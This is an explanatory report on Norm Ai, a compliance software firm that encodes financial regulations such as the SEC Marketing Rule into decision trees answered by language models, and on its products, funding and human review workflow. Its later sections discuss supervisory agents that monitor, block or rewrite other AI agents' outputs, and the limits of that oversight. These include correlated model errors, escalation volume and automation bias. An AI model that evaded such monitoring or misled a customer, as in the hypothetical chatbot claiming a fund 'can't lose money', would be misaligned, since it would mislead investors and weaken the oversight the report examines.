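# Norm Ai's compliance agents and how they turn regulations into machine-checkable rules

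## What does Norm Ai sell, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Norm Ai is a New York company that sells software for compliance review, which checks that a firm's material follows regulations and the firm's own policies before the firm publishes or acts on it. Most of its known customers are large financial institutions such as asset managers and insurers. The software uses language models, AI systems that can read a passage and answer questions about it. Norm Ai builds them into what it calls regulatory AI agents, programs that each apply one encoded regulation or policy to the material a client submits. An affiliated law firm, Norm Law, has used the same technology for legal work since November 2025. Nearly everything public about the products comes from the company, its investors and its clients, and many of the investors are also clients.

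### Compliance review

Suppose an asset manager wants to publish a two-page brochure for a private fund. The brochure gives the fund's past returns, claims that the fund beat its competitors and quotes a satisfied investor. Each of these creates a legal duty. If the manager shows returns before fees, it must also show returns after fees. It must disclose any payment to the investor for the quote. And it must have proof that the fund beat its competitors in case a regulator asks for it.

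Those duties come from the Marketing Rule (Rule 206(4)-1), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. The rule governs advertisements by US investment advisers, the firms that manage money or advise on securities for a fee. It forbids misleading statements, factual claims that the adviser has no reasonable basis to think it could substantiate, and discussion of benefits without a fair account of the risks. It also sets conditions on performance figures, testimonials and ratings.

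The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the securities industry's self-regulatory body, has a similar rule for communications by US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. FINRA Rule 2210 requires those communications to be fair and balanced. A registered principal (a supervisor with the relevant license) must approve most kinds of material before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and the firm must file some categories with FINRA.

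The SEC's rule does not require this approval, but advisers must keep written compliance procedures, and these commonly require the compliance department to read every advertisement before it is used. Insurers face a similar problem because US states regulate insurance advertising, and an insurer that sells variable annuities through a broker-dealer is also subject to FINRA's rule.

Compliance officers review each draft line by line, sometimes with help from in-house lawyers. They trace factual claims back to documents, check that the right disclosures are there and up to date, and return the draft with comments. The marketing team then rewrites it and sends it back. At a large firm, several people may have to sign off in turn, and a firm that sells in several countries has several sets of rules to apply. Saifr, another vendor of compliance software, calls the work "manual, time-consuming,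 and costly" and warns that doing it badly can lead to fines and reputational damage. Saifr, like Norm Ai, has a product to sell, but the procedure alone accounts for much of the delay because every draft has to wait for one of a small number of qualified people.

Norm Ai's founder, John Nay, first described the problem as too much regulation. In an open letter from January 2024, Nay (2024) wrote that the number of restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", in the US Code of Federal Regulations had risen from 400,000 to over 1,000,000 in 50 years. Nay called the result regulatory "sludge" and argued that even earnest, well-funded organizations struggle to comply with a routine thousand-page regulation. The word count is a weak measure of what a marketing department faces, because it covers the whole Code, including the rules on aircraft, food and pesticides, and only a small part of the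 Code applies to a fund brochure.

The company's later argument is about the volume of material, and it fits the product better. Norm Ai's main product page, *Regulated Content Review*, describes a "compliance gap" in which firms produce more content under more complex rules, but their capacity to review it hasn't grown. *Rethinking the Marketing Value Chain with AI-Powered Regulated Content Review*, a Norm Ai webinar for marketing and compliance teams, ties the growth to generative AI, which lets marketers write more and tailor it to more audiences. The company doesn't quantify the increase, but its reasoning is easy to accept. If a language model can draft fifty versions of an email in a minute and a person must approve each one, review becomes the bottleneck instead of writing.

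### The products

Norm Ai's main product, and the one with the best evidence of use, reviews regulated content. Clients submit marketing material, client communications, fund disclosures, investor presentations or social media posts as text, video or audio. The agents flag possible violations and give a reason and a citation for each. Norm Ai says its library covers more than 100 regulations across the US, UK, EU, Canada and Asia-Pacific. Lawyers on its staff, called Legal Engineers, encode the rules and keep them current. The product also includes a library of approved disclosures, a "Fact Bank" of validated claims that the software uses to check new ones, a record store, and a way to file material with FINRA from within the platform.

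The insurer Prudential Financial is a named user. In Norm Ai's *Inside Prudential’s Marketing Transformation*, Ashley Cheretes of Prudential says the software finds the right issues before they become bottlenecks, leaving human reviewers more time for questions of judgment. The two companies began with the marketing content that AI had affected most, and Legal Engineers encoded Prudential's policies, product language and tone. As a client's testimonial on a vendor's website, this is good evidence that Prudential uses the product but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

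The second product completes due-diligence questionnaires and requests for proposals. Investors send the questionnaires, which are often long, to a fund manager before committing money. A request for proposals invites firms to compete for business. Both ask many of the same questions every time. According to RegTech Analyst's *Norm Ai launches AI DDQ & RFP completion for compliance*, the software searches approved answers and earlier questionnaires. If it finds an exact match, it inserts the old answer word for word. For a partial match, it drafts an answer with citations, and if it finds nothing, it marks the gap for a person to fill. The article relays the company's account and names no client, so it does not document the product in use.

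A third product puts a compliance check inside Microsoft 365, following a partnership with Microsoft that Norm Ai announced in February 2026. According to Norm Ai's listing in Microsoft's marketplace, an employee writing in Word, Outlook or Teams can open the agent through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The agent compares the text with the SEC Marketing Rule and common disclosure requirements, suggests missing disclosures, and looks for material non-public information, meaning undisclosed facts that could move a share price. The aim is to catch content that would never reach a formal review. But the employee has to ask for the check, so an email may go out unchecked if its author sees no problem with it. The agent is on the market, and the listing names no users.

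The fourth product, supervision of other AI agents, is the most ambitious and the least documented, and for now it is best treated as mainly announced. Norm Ai's agent reviews the work of another company's AI agent to check that it is behaving properly. *Norm Ai nabs $120M at $1.2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) describes this as a second layer of verification before the work reaches a human. Nay promised in the 2024 letter that it would come "soon". In its July 2026 funding announcement, Norm Ai (2026) wrote that clients were "increasingly" deploying the technology this way, but it named none of them. It also listed further development of these supervisory agents among the uses for the new money.

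### From regulatory AI to agentic law

Nay founded the company in July 2023, after more than a decade of research on AI and law, most recently at CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics. He had also been the founding chief executive of Brooklyn Investment Group, an investment software company that was itself an SEC-registered adviser and so subject to SEC rules. Norm Ai announced its plans in January 2024, along with $11.1 million in seed funding led by the investment firm Coatue. Coatue also led a later round of $27 million. The company raised another $48 million in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone, Vanguard Invest Funds in Compliance AI Startup* (2025) reports that this money came from Coatue, the Salesforce co-founder Marc Benioff and funds tied to several large financial institutions.

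In November 2025 the asset manager Blackstone invested $50 million more in Norm Ai, and LawNext reported that Norm Law LLP launched alongside the investment. Norm Law acts as outside counsel, mainly for financial clients. Bloomberg Law's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces ‘Future,’ Joining AI Law Firm* reported that AI agents complete first drafts, which lawyers supervise and review, and that the firm was taking shape in collaboration with Blackstone's legal department. Mike Schmidtberger, once chair of the executive committee at the large US firm Sidley Austin, became Norm Law's chairman in January 2026. Norm Law charges by outcome instead of by the hour, and it opened a Washington office in August 2026, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026).

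Norm Ai's responsibility for the quality of this legal work is less clear than some coverage suggests. Legal Tech Monitor's *Norm Ai Hits Unicorn Status with $120M Series C* (2026) argues that the law firm puts the company's AI "directly on the hook" in a way that a software vendor's technology is not. But according to the small print on Norm Ai's *We build the interface between law and AI*, Norm Law is an independent firm, only its licensed attorneys give legal advice, and Norm Ai supplies the technology. So an asset manager that runs a brochure through Norm Ai's compliance product has bought a software check, and cannot treat the result as a lawyer's opinion if the SEC later objects.

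The company's vocabulary changed when the law firm was added. In 2024 Nay used "Regulatory AI" to mean turning regulations into computer programs that make compliance determinations. A determination is the agent's answer on whether material meets a requirement, with its reason. By 2026 the company used a broader term, "agentic law", which Norm Ai's *Agentic Law* defines as "the embedding of law into AI agents". This covers compliance review, the deals and contracts that Norm Law handles, consulting for legal departments, and the question of how to make AI agents in general obey the law. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?*, Nay contrasted the approach with copilots, AI assistants that help a lawyer who still does the work. In agentic law, the agent makes the first pass and the lawyer supervises.

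Some of Norm Ai's newer projects have little to do with advertisements. In April 2026 the company launched the Legal AGI (artificial general intelligence) Lab, a research group whose topics include what it would mean in law for an AI system to have an intention and how well AI agents reason about legal questions (Norm Ai, 2026). In July the company and the state of Delaware proposed to test a new type of legal entity for AI agents. Norm Ai also announced its largest funding round that month, $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion, led by Khosla Ventures. It has now raised more than $260 million in total.

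By late 2026, Norm Ai was describing compliance as its starting point. Its *About Norm* opens with "We began by empowering people in high-stakes legal and compliance work", then presents Norm Law as the first of several professional services firms that the company plans to build around AI agents. The company still sells its compliance review product, the best documented of its products, but no longer puts it at the center of how it describes itself.

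In November 2026 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer hired six legal engineers from Norm Ai, to start from December (Lagonsin, 2026, *Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer hires six legal engineers*). Norm Ai had said in an April article that 50 attorneys were writing code at its offices. If that number still held and all six came from this group, the company lost roughly one in eight of the people who do its most distinctive work. The hiring also suggests that large law firms would like to have attorneys who can write code in-house.

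### Investors, clients and the $35 trillion

Several of the institutions that vouch for Norm Ai also own part of it. Blackstone has invested repeatedly, and Legal Tech Monitor calls it a prominent user. Bain Capital has also invested, and Matt Harris, a partner at its venture arm, said in the July funding announcement that Norm Ai "powers internal regulated workflows at Bain Capital" and that Norm Law represents the firm in deals. New York Life is an investor with a product partnership, and its chief compliance officer, Sandi Tillotson, sits on Norm Ai's regulatory advisory board. Vanguard is an investor too, and Norm Ai's list of press coverage includes a December 2025 *Fortune* article about Vanguard's technology plans that featured Norm Ai's compliance software. Khosla Ventures, which led the July round, had become a client of Norm Law by September, when the law firm advised it on an investment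 in Asymm Labs. TIAA and Citi have also invested, though neither has spoken publicly as a client in the same way. Prudential, by contrast, is not on any published list of investors.

When an institution that has used a product buys shares in its maker, the investment is some evidence that it values the product. But as a shareholder it gains when other firms become customers, which makes its praise less reliable, especially general praise of the kind in funding announcements. Its statement that it uses the product is more credible, because a large regulated institution would have little reason to invent that.

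The figure Norm Ai displays most prominently on its home page is the "over $35T in combined assets" managed by institutions that it says trust it, but this is a poor guide to how much they use the software. The figure adds up the money these institutions manage for their own customers. It does not measure how many documents the agents review, how many employees use them or what the clients pay. A manager of $5 trillion adds $5 trillion to the total whether it lets one team of ten people try the software or sends every advertisement through the agents. The figure rose from over $30 trillion in the July 2026 announcement to $35 trillion by October, and one large new client or a rise in the markets could explain the whole increase.

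## How is a regulation turned into something a machine can check?

Norm Ai's lawyers break a regulation into small questions and arrange them in a decision tree, where the answers lead through branches to a conclusion. A language model answers the questions that need judgment, and ordinary computer code determines which question comes next and how the answers combine. Norm Ai has described this method in articles, interviews and job advertisements, but it doesn't publish its trees.

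### From legal text to decision tree

A Legal Engineer, a non-practicing lawyer, does this work, starting with the regulation and the regulator's explanation of it. In an interview printed in Norm Ai's *What is a Regulatory AI Agent?* (2025), Nay said the SEC Marketing Rule is about 430 pages long. Nearly all of that is the SEC's commentary, and the binding text takes up less than four pages of the Federal Register (2021). The commentary matters because it shows how the SEC interprets the rule.

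The Legal Engineer then splits the text into separate requirements. Each must be narrow enough for a language model to assess reliably, according to Norm Ai's late-2025 job advertisement, *Legal Engineer*. Healy (2026), the company's head of Legal Engineering, writes that the resulting structures can have hundreds of components.

The Legal Engineer then builds the tree in LEAP, the Legal Engineering Automation Platform, by clicking and dragging instead of programming. Norm Ai represents its trees in its own notation, which it calls a Domain Specific Language (a programming language made for one subject). The notation provides a version of the regulation that people can read and one that a computer can run.

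The lawyers write guidance into each question before the agent reads any client's document. Without it, the language model would have to infer what the SEC means by a word like "balanced". Vanderbilt Law's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents* describes a lecture in which Nay said that some of this guidance comes from outside counsel. Nay also said that lawyers should build the agents themselves, because an expert usually has to explain the subject to a software engineer, who then builds the system, and "there's a lot of translation there". Lawyers can avoid that step by using a tool that needs no programming.

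Nay uses a language model because many legal standards are too nuanced for ordinary code. A program can compare dates to check whether two performance figures cover the same period, but no such test exists for whether an advertisement treats risk in a "fair and balanced" way. That depends on what the advertisement promises, how prominently it mentions the risks and who will read it.

The SEC's Marketing Rule combines general prohibitions, which the SEC calls "principles-based" in its commentary, with more specific conditions, which it calls "design standards". The specific conditions cover performance figures, testimonials and other outside statements. Code can check more of these conditions than of the general prohibitions, but not all of them. For example, deciding whether two figures have "equal prominence" on a page takes some judgment.

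### One line of an advertisement

The following tree is an illustration based on the text of the Marketing Rule, and Norm Ai's own tree may look quite different. Suppose a private fund's brochure contains the line "Our fund has beaten the market every year since 2015." The fund opened in January 2013 and trailed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, in its first two years. From 2015 to 2025, it beat the index every year before fees and every year except 2019 after fees.

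The adviser plans to send the brochure to forty prospective investors. That makes it an advertisement, since the rule covers communications to more than one person that offer the adviser's services. The agent might then work through these questions:

1. Does the line make an untrue statement of a material fact, or omit a fact without which it misleads (paragraph (a)(1))? The language model compares the line with the fund's records. The claim is true before fees and false after fees, and the line doesn't mention fees. The Legal Engineer's guidance might tell the model to read an unqualified claim as one about what investors actually received. On that reading, the line fails.
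2. Does the adviser have a reasonable basis for believing that it could substantiate the claim if the SEC asked (paragraph (a)(2))? Code can check whether the adviser has attached a supporting document, and the language model can check whether the document supports the claim. Here the adviser has attached only a spreadsheet of returns before fees, which supports a narrower claim. The line fails again.
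3. Does the brochure discuss a benefit without fair and balanced treatment of the material risks (paragraph (a)(4))? Eleven years of beating the market suggests a benefit, so the model has to search the rest of the brochure for the risks. If it finds one sentence in small print on the last page, it must judge whether that balances a headline on the first.
4. Does the brochure present performance results and time periods fairly (paragraph (a)(6))? Starting in 2015 leaves out the two years in which the fund did worst against the index. The agent can detect this only if it has the fund's full record, because nothing in the line itself reveals when the fund opened.
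5. Does the brochure present gross performance, meaning results before fees (paragraph (d)(1))? If so, it must also present net performance, meaning results after fees. But the line gives no figures, and the rule's text doesn't settle whether a bare claim to have beaten the market counts as "performance results". The Legal Engineer has to choose a reading.
6. Does the brochure give results for one, five and ten years (paragraph (d)(2))? The rule exempts private funds from this requirement, so code skips the question.

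Code then combines the answers. The rule makes it unlawful to distribute an advertisement that violates any of its paragraphs, so one failure is enough to make the brochure non-compliant, however well it does elsewhere. Some questions have a more complicated structure inside them. An advertisement passes (d)(1) in either of two ways:

- it presents no gross performance, or
- it also presents net performance, *and* gives it at least equal prominence, *and* makes the two easy to compare, *and* covers the same period, *and* uses the same type of return and method of calculation.

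The language model supplies the individual answers here, but it cannot change the "or" and the "and"s.

The result is the agent's determination, and Nay says the agents also explain how to fix a problem. A better line would be "After fees, the fund beat the S&P 500 in 10 of its 13 full calendar years", with the risks properly explained nearby and the supporting records on file. Bain Capital Ventures' *Norm Ai Is Using AI to Clean Up the 'Sludge'*, an investor's account, describes a Norm Ai module that finds and tracks evidence for significant claims.

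### Layers, reviewers and updates

Two firms can read the same requirement differently or accept different amounts of risk. Norm Ai therefore separates a base layer, which holds the general reading of a rule, from a client layer, which adds one client's own interpretation and risk tolerance. Healy's example is paragraph (a)(5) of the Marketing Rule, which lets an adviser refer to specific investment advice only if it presents that advice in a fair and balanced way.

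If a brochure describes one very profitable investment, the base layer might check whether the brochure explains how the adviser chose that example and whether it hides less successful ones. One client might add a requirement that its marketing staff list every investment the fund made that year, while another might accept a short statement of the selection criteria. The same brochure could then pass at one firm and fail at the other, even though both apply the same SEC rule. According to Healy, every subsection of every regulation on the platform has these two layers.

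The client layer also holds the client's internal rules. Norm Ai says that Legal Engineers tuned agents for New York Life to the insurer's internal guidelines as well as to outside regulations, and that the insurer's compliance staff still make the final decisions.

Norm Ai borrowed its procedure for reviewing changes from software engineering, where a second programmer usually checks new code. A Legal Engineer who changes the representation of a public rule must submit the change to another certified Legal Engineer, according to Norm Ai's *What is Legal Engineering?* (2025). The company has described this requirement only for public rules, so it is unclear whether a second lawyer also checks each client layer.

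Norm Ai runs its own certification. New recruits take a course of several weeks on how language models work and how to use the company's tools, and must pass before they build anything for clients. Healy writes that the curriculum changes every month. The late-2025 advertisement required a law degree and at least three years of legal or regulatory work, but no technical experience with AI. The company expected a new Legal Engineer to design and test agents independently within 60 days, and to lead the delivery of one within 90, from interpreting the source to putting the agent into use. That is little time to prepare someone to decide what a regulation means, so the second reviewer matters more.

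Legal Engineers also have to keep the trees current. In Norm Ai's account of a typical working day, they start by reviewing updates from regulators, including the SEC and FINRA. Some updates require new branches. For example, the SEC's previous advertising rule banned testimonials about an adviser, so a tree for that rule would have needed only one question about them. The 2021 Marketing Rule allows testimonials under conditions, including disclosure of any payment and, in most paid cases, a written agreement. A Legal Engineer would have had to replace the single question with a branch covering these conditions, while leaving unrelated branches alone.

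An encoded rule can become out of date even if the regulation isn't amended, because SEC staff also issue no-action letters, in which they say that they would not recommend enforcement against a particular practice. The SEC acknowledged that advisers had come to depend on a large number of these letters to fill gaps in the old rule.

### Rules as code, and the single prompt

Norm Ai's method lies between two simpler ones. The first is "rules as code", in which people translate a law fully into formal logic that a computer can execute. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) gives the example of M++, a project that formalized French tax law. *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs* (Sileno and Marino) lists 13 notations and frameworks for legal rules and contracts from the past decade or so. Stanford Law School's *Deon* (2025) describes a newer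 one, DeonLang, an Italian company's notation that sorts legal text into categories such as obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Norm Ai advertises its own notation as the first for "fully representing regulatory requirements in AI code". Given these predecessors, that claim can be true only if "AI code" means something narrow, such as a notation with language models built in.

Translating a regulation fully into code has the advantage that the same facts always produce the same answer, and anyone who can read the code can see why. This suits tax law, where most of the inputs are amounts, dates and categories, but it works badly for vague terms. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on self-driving cars in which logic-based systems had trouble with concepts such as reasonableness. A pure rules-as-code version of the Marketing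 Rule could still include the question "Is the treatment of risk fair and balanced?", but a person would have to type in the answer, so the program would automate only the easy part of the review.

The other simple method is to give a language model the whole regulation and the whole advertisement in one prompt and ask whether the advertisement complies. Nay rejected this in January 2024, saying in Bloomberg Law's *Norm AI Raised $11.1 Million With Aim to Aid Compliance Chiefs* (2024), "The models fall over immediately, it's just way too complicated." That was a fair description of models then, but it is a weak argument now because current models can read hundreds of pages at once and reason about them far better. A single prompt also costs little and needs no new tree when the rule changes. It lets the model consider the whole document together, which helps when a brochure is misleading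 overall even though each sentence is defensible.

The better argument for the tree today is that people can inspect it. A model that answers one large question may skip a requirement, and its user has no easy way to tell. With a tree, the agent records an answer at each question it reaches, so a compliance officer who disagrees can find the step where the reasoning went wrong. Constant and colleagues make a similar case for their combination of language models, legal decision paths and probability calculations, which they apply to California's rules for autonomous cars. They argue that a manufacturer sued over a car's decision will have to explain each step of the legal reasoning. An adviser under SEC examination would be in a similar position.

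Splitting a rule into questions also creates new ways to fail. If a model answers each of 20 questions correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). An early mistake can also cause the agent to skip later questions. For example, if the model wrongly answers that a brochure presents no gross performance, the agent skips the question about net performance. A tree can also miss a problem that no single question covers, so it needs some broad questions too. One comes from paragraph (a)(7) of the Marketing Rule, which says an advertisement may not "otherwise be materially misleading". To answer it, a language model must look at the whole document, just as it would with a single prompt.

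The three methods differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model. Norm Ai's *Bridging Law and Code with Legal Engineering* (2025) presents the combination as a way to get the flexibility of legal language and the scalability of code. It provides some of both, but it also has the drawbacks of both, since lawyers have to build and maintain the structure and the model's answers can still be wrong.

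### Whose reading of the law?

The main objection to encoding is that it fixes one reading of a rule that reasonable lawyers read differently. For the fifth question above, someone has to decide whether "beaten the market" counts as a performance result, and the agent then applies that decision every time. Legislators and regulators often leave wording vague on purpose so that it can fit cases they did not foresee. The SEC wrote that the Marketing Rule's general prohibitions would give advisers "a broad framework" for deciding how to present their advertisements, and a tree removes part of that freedom.

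Nay told the Vanderbilt audience that encoding a regulation takes "a lot of upfront work", but that the cost can eventually be spread over everyone subject to it. Reusing the encoding also spreads any mistake in it. A law firm that misreads a rule gives bad advice to its own clients, one matter at a time, while an error in Norm Ai's base layer could lead many large institutions to publish the same violation or delete the same harmless sentence.

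Norm Ai's staff can consult former regulators, including the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes and Ben Lawsky, who once headed New York's Department of Financial Services. These advisers can probably predict how an agency would read a doubtful phrase, but their view doesn't bind the SEC. Norm Ai also uses peer review. Sileno and Marino argue that translating a text well into a formal notation requires both understanding the text and skill with the notation. A second Legal Engineer should be good at catching mistakes in the notation. Misreadings of the text are harder to catch, because both lawyers had the same training and may misread it in the same way.

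The client layer is a better answer. Where the law is really open to interpretation, the adviser can choose its own reading, and the SEC will hold the adviser responsible. But this also lets the adviser choose a convenient reading, and Norm Ai has not said publicly whether a client layer can relax a requirement in the base layer or only add to it.

The company also points out that its agents give a reason for every determination. This helps, and it is encoding's strongest advantage over ordinary practice. Compliance officers also apply contestable readings of the law, and two officers at the same firm may disagree without either writing their reading down. An encoded reading is at least explicit, so a client can find it and challenge it. The objection therefore seems strongest when clients accept the base layer without examining it, and much weaker when their own lawyers have reviewed the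 tree.

### From no-code trees to chains of agents

The method has changed quickly, and most published descriptions cover the earlier version. According to Healy, lawyers built structured logic in LEAP in 2024, embedding regulations directly into the system. They may have relied on programmers more than this suggests. In *Legal Engineer Senior Analyst*, a job advertisement from about the start of 2025, Norm Ai asked lawyers to help develop representations of the law that "can be used by developers" to create the agents. By late 2025 the company was advertising for lawyers who would build agents themselves with no-code tools.

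Norm Ai added the client layers between late 2024 and mid-2025, along with systematic tests comparing language models. *Legal Engineering* (Nay, 2025) still described lawyers without programming experience who "become cyborgs" with the company's tools. Within months, AI coding assistants had made the no-code approach less necessary. Lawyers who had never programmed began to write web applications and agents that work with email, and Healy says some showed clients working prototypes within days of having the idea. By April 2026, Legal Engineers were building chains of agents, with each agent handling part of a longer analysis. The lawyers set the objectives, evaluate the results and make corrections.

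Norm Ai has not disclosed how much of the decision-tree design these chains still use. Some of it may well remain, since Healy writes that the structured logic of 2024 became the engine for live compliance reviews. A decision tree follows a path that a lawyer laid out in advance, while an agent with an objective may choose some of its own steps, which could make it better at handling unusual documents but harder to audit.

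On its current technology page, Norm Ai says that attorneys build, test and refine every agent before deployment, but it gives few other details. The company has not published the notation, the guidance inside the questions or a complete encoding of any regulation. It also has not said publicly which language models the agents now use. In January 2024 Nay said only that the models came from several suppliers, including OpenAI.

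## What happens to a document under review, and who decides?

Norm Ai's agents read a client's marketing material and similar documents first and point out problems, and the client's own reviewers decide what to do about them. Norm Ai also markets agents that check the output of other AI agents, and those can block or change a message before any person sees it.

### From upload to filing

Suppose a fund company wants to publish a brochure for a mutual fund through its own broker-dealer. The brochure says the fund has lower fees than 90% of its competitors and calls it "the smart choice for retirement". It also includes last year's version of the firm's standard risk disclosure.

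An employee uploads the brochure and tags it, perhaps by product and audience. The tags determine which reviewers receive it, and Norm Ai says the review stages can follow the firm's existing sign-off order. The agents check each line against regulations, the firm's policies and its preferred tone, and they can apply several countries' rules at once. An agent might flag "the smart choice for retirement" as unbalanced, cite FINRA Rule 2210 and propose a sentence that mentions the risk of loss.

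Every standard disclosure in the client's library has its own agent, which specifies when the disclosure applies, where it belongs and how it must read. One of these agents should detect that the brochure's risk disclosure is out of date, or that the right text is in the wrong place.

The software also flags any factual claim that the firm's documents don't support, and it can insert validated facts from the Fact Bank, with references, into later documents. These facts can go out of date. The claim comparing fees, for example, could become false when competitors change theirs. A brochure that matched the old entry would still pass, so the check depends on someone keeping the entries current.

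Norm Ai says that when its agent finds no authoritative source for a suggestion, it flags the issue instead of writing unsourced text. For example, if the marketing team adds that the fund is "trusted by more teachers than any other" and the firm has no document to support it, the agent should ask for evidence rather than make up a statistic. This is a sensible guard against invented facts, a well-known fault of language models, but it doesn't help when the agent misreads a real source or when the source is a rule whose meaning lawyers dispute.

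The reviewers can approve, adjust or override any suggestion. They can also tag colleagues, leave comments and look up earlier decisions, which Bain Capital Ventures describes as a way to move these conversations out of email. A log records the edits, comments and determinations. The final brochure and its supporting records then go into storage that Norm Ai says complies with SEC Rule 17a-4, which governs how broker-dealers keep records. The storage is "write once, read many", so nobody can alter a record after saving it. The firm can file the brochure with FINRA from the same platform.

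It is not yet clear whether the law requires firms to keep all AI outputs and agent activity. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a podcast by the law firm Reed Smith, discusses when these become records that a firm must retain. Robert Cruz of Smarsh, who took part, said the question was still "on the table" after two years. Logging every rejected suggestion gives a firm a fuller defense if a regulator asks how it approved a brochure, but also creates a fuller record of the warnings it ignored.

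### Checks while drafting

In the process above, the compliance department learns of a problem after the marketing team has finished a draft. Norm Ai's Microsoft products let writers run the first check themselves. In February, Norm Ai (2026) described a version of its review inside Word and PowerPoint that attaches each comment to the relevant text or slide and lets the user apply the change there. Business teams fix the simple problems themselves, so fewer should remain when the draft reaches formal approval.

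The agent for Microsoft 365 Copilot followed in May. Besides checking text, it can verify information against approved sources and answer employees' questions about policies and procedures, according to Norm Ai (2026). Norm Ai also says the agent logs every review and can insert the required disclosure.

Moving the check earlier probably saves time, since a writer can correct a missing disclosure in seconds, whereas a compliance officer would have to send the draft back. But the writer wants the text to persuade and usually has less legal training than the officer. The writer might reword a flagged sentence until the flag disappears, without removing the misleading impression that caused it. The compliance officer would then receive a draft with no flags and have less reason to read it closely.

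The officer still reads the result of the AI's check on a brochure. For an email that would never have gone to formal review, the only human overseeing the check is the person who wrote the email. That is still better than the email going unchecked, as it would have without the AI.

### The human role and the three levels of automation

Legal Engineers supervise the agents, while the client's reviewers make the decisions about documents. The Legal Engineers check the quality of the tool, so a lawyer at Norm Ai has not necessarily read any given brochure. At Norm Law, by contrast, a licensed attorney must review and sign off on everything before it goes out, according to the American Arbitration Association.

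Even if the agents find no problems, a person must still give any approval the law requires, such as a registered principal's approval of a brochure when FINRA's rule calls for it. Where the law requires no such approval, the firm's own procedures determine how much a person must read. Norm Ai says reviewers "stay fully in control", but a reviewer who can override a suggestion isn't necessarily required to examine it.

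Nay described three levels of automation to Bain Capital Ventures, and Norm Ai's current products fit on that scale as follows.

| Level | What the software does | What people do | Norm Ai's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Finds what does not comply | Work out the fixes and make them | Flags on submitted material |
| Two | Also lists the fixes | Make the fixes | Suggested edits in the review platform, Word and PowerPoint |
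| Three | Also makes the fixes | Not specified | Inserting approved disclosures; changing another AI agent's output |

The document review product is mostly at level two. It reaches level three for some narrow tasks, such as inserting a disclosure the client has already approved. This is less risky than rewriting a sales claim because the wording is fixed and the software chooses only whether and where to insert it. Nay expected customers to move up the scale gradually. Citi, another investor, says in *Investing in Norm Ai to Transform Regulatory Compliance with Generative AI* that the company expects its agents to work autonomously one day.

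The scale measures how much of the work the software does, not who has the final say. A firm could let an agent make every correction and still have a compliance officer read the finished brochure, while a firm at level one could have staff who don't take the agent's flags seriously. A client that wants to know how much human control it has should therefore ask what can be released without a person's approval.

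### Agents that check other agents

Norm Ai's plan to supervise other companies' AI agents began as a proposal for lawyers using AI. In early 2024, Megan Ma, then assistant director of Stanford's CodeX, and Nay compared these lawyers to drivers of partly self-driving cars, which sound an alarm when the driver needs to take the wheel. Their paper, *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI*, proposed "supervisory AI agents" as a similar alarm. The agents would monitor an AI system continuously, flag problems and leave decisions to a human expert.

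Ma and Nay demonstrated this with a chatbot that answers regulatory questions. If one supervisory agent classified a question as outside the chatbot's field, it sent the question and the chatbot's answer to a lawyer. A second agent checked for malicious inputs and a third for personal data, and each ended the conversation if it flagged any. The interface also labeled each message as human or AI. Ma and Nay gave no error rates, so the demonstration shows how the parts fit together but not how well they work. Software still made some decisions alone, since an agent could end a conversation without a lawyer's approval.

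*Supervisory AI Agents for Legal Professional Rules of Conduct* (Ma and Hutcheson, 2024) continued the work on lawyers that July. Nay applied the idea to business in general. *Norm Ai Partners With Stanford CodeX On Agentic AI Governance* reports his forecast that AI will split into business agents, which do jobs such as marketing and customer service, and compliance agents, which monitor them. He expects this because, he says, human compliance staff are "inevitably too slow" to review what business agents produce. In the lecture that Vanderbilt Law described, Nay said humans would remain in the loop "at the highest level" while software handled much of the work below that level.

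By June 2026 Norm Ai was marketing a supervisory agent, which its *Supervisory AI* describes. Suppose a fund company's chatbot is about to tell a customer that a bond fund "can't lose money". The supervisory agent can stop the message, change the wording or add a missing risk disclosure. If the message is acceptable, the agent can confirm that and return a record of the check. It can also pick out customer complaints from chats and pass them to staff, and it can monitor exchanges between two AI agents "where no human is in the loop", for example to stop one from sending the other a customer's personal data. Compliance staff follow this activity on a dashboard. A firm can also run the checks afterwards, which catches violations but doesn't prevent them.

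This gives software more authority than the 2024 alarm did. When the agent rewrites the chatbot's answer, the customer reads it a second later, and no expert has made a decision about it. People set the rules in advance, handle the cases the agent escalates, and check the logs afterwards.

In autumn 2026, Norm Ai treated this as a present need. It wrote in a November article that companies were already deploying agents in high-stakes roles with little or no human involvement, and that this would increase. In October, its home page listed governing AI agents in regulated environments as one of its main activities, alongside its legal and compliance work.

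The volume of actions AI agents take limits how much humans at the top can supervise. Norm Ai writes of agents that take millions of regulated actions a day. If one firm's agents take a million and the supervisory agent escalates 1% of them, staff receive 10,000 cases a day. At three minutes per case, that is full-time work for more than 60 people. The firm would have to escalate far fewer cases and trust the software with the rest.

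Kolt (2026), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, doubts that monitoring and other conventional controls will work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Norm Ai's agents are as fast as the ones they check, but its answer on interpretation is weaker. Lawyers can inspect the questions in an encoded rule, but a language model still supplies the answers, and Norm Ai found that leading models reach the same conclusion on a legal question only about 90% of the time. If the business agent and the supervisory agent run on similar models, they may also make the same mistake. Artificial Lawyer's *Norm Ai Bags $48m To Police Your AI Agents* (2025) raised the question of who will guard the guards when Norm Ai received funding for this work in March 2025. Norm Ai relies on its Legal Engineers and the client's compliance staff, who can test the agents and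 examine samples of their work but can't read everything.

### Do reviewers catch what the agents miss?

Human review could fail in two ways. Reviewers may start to approve the agent's findings by habit, especially if the first few hundred were right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may also read only the flagged lines and overlook violations the agent missed. False alarms on compliant material add to the risk because reviewers learn to dismiss flags quickly.

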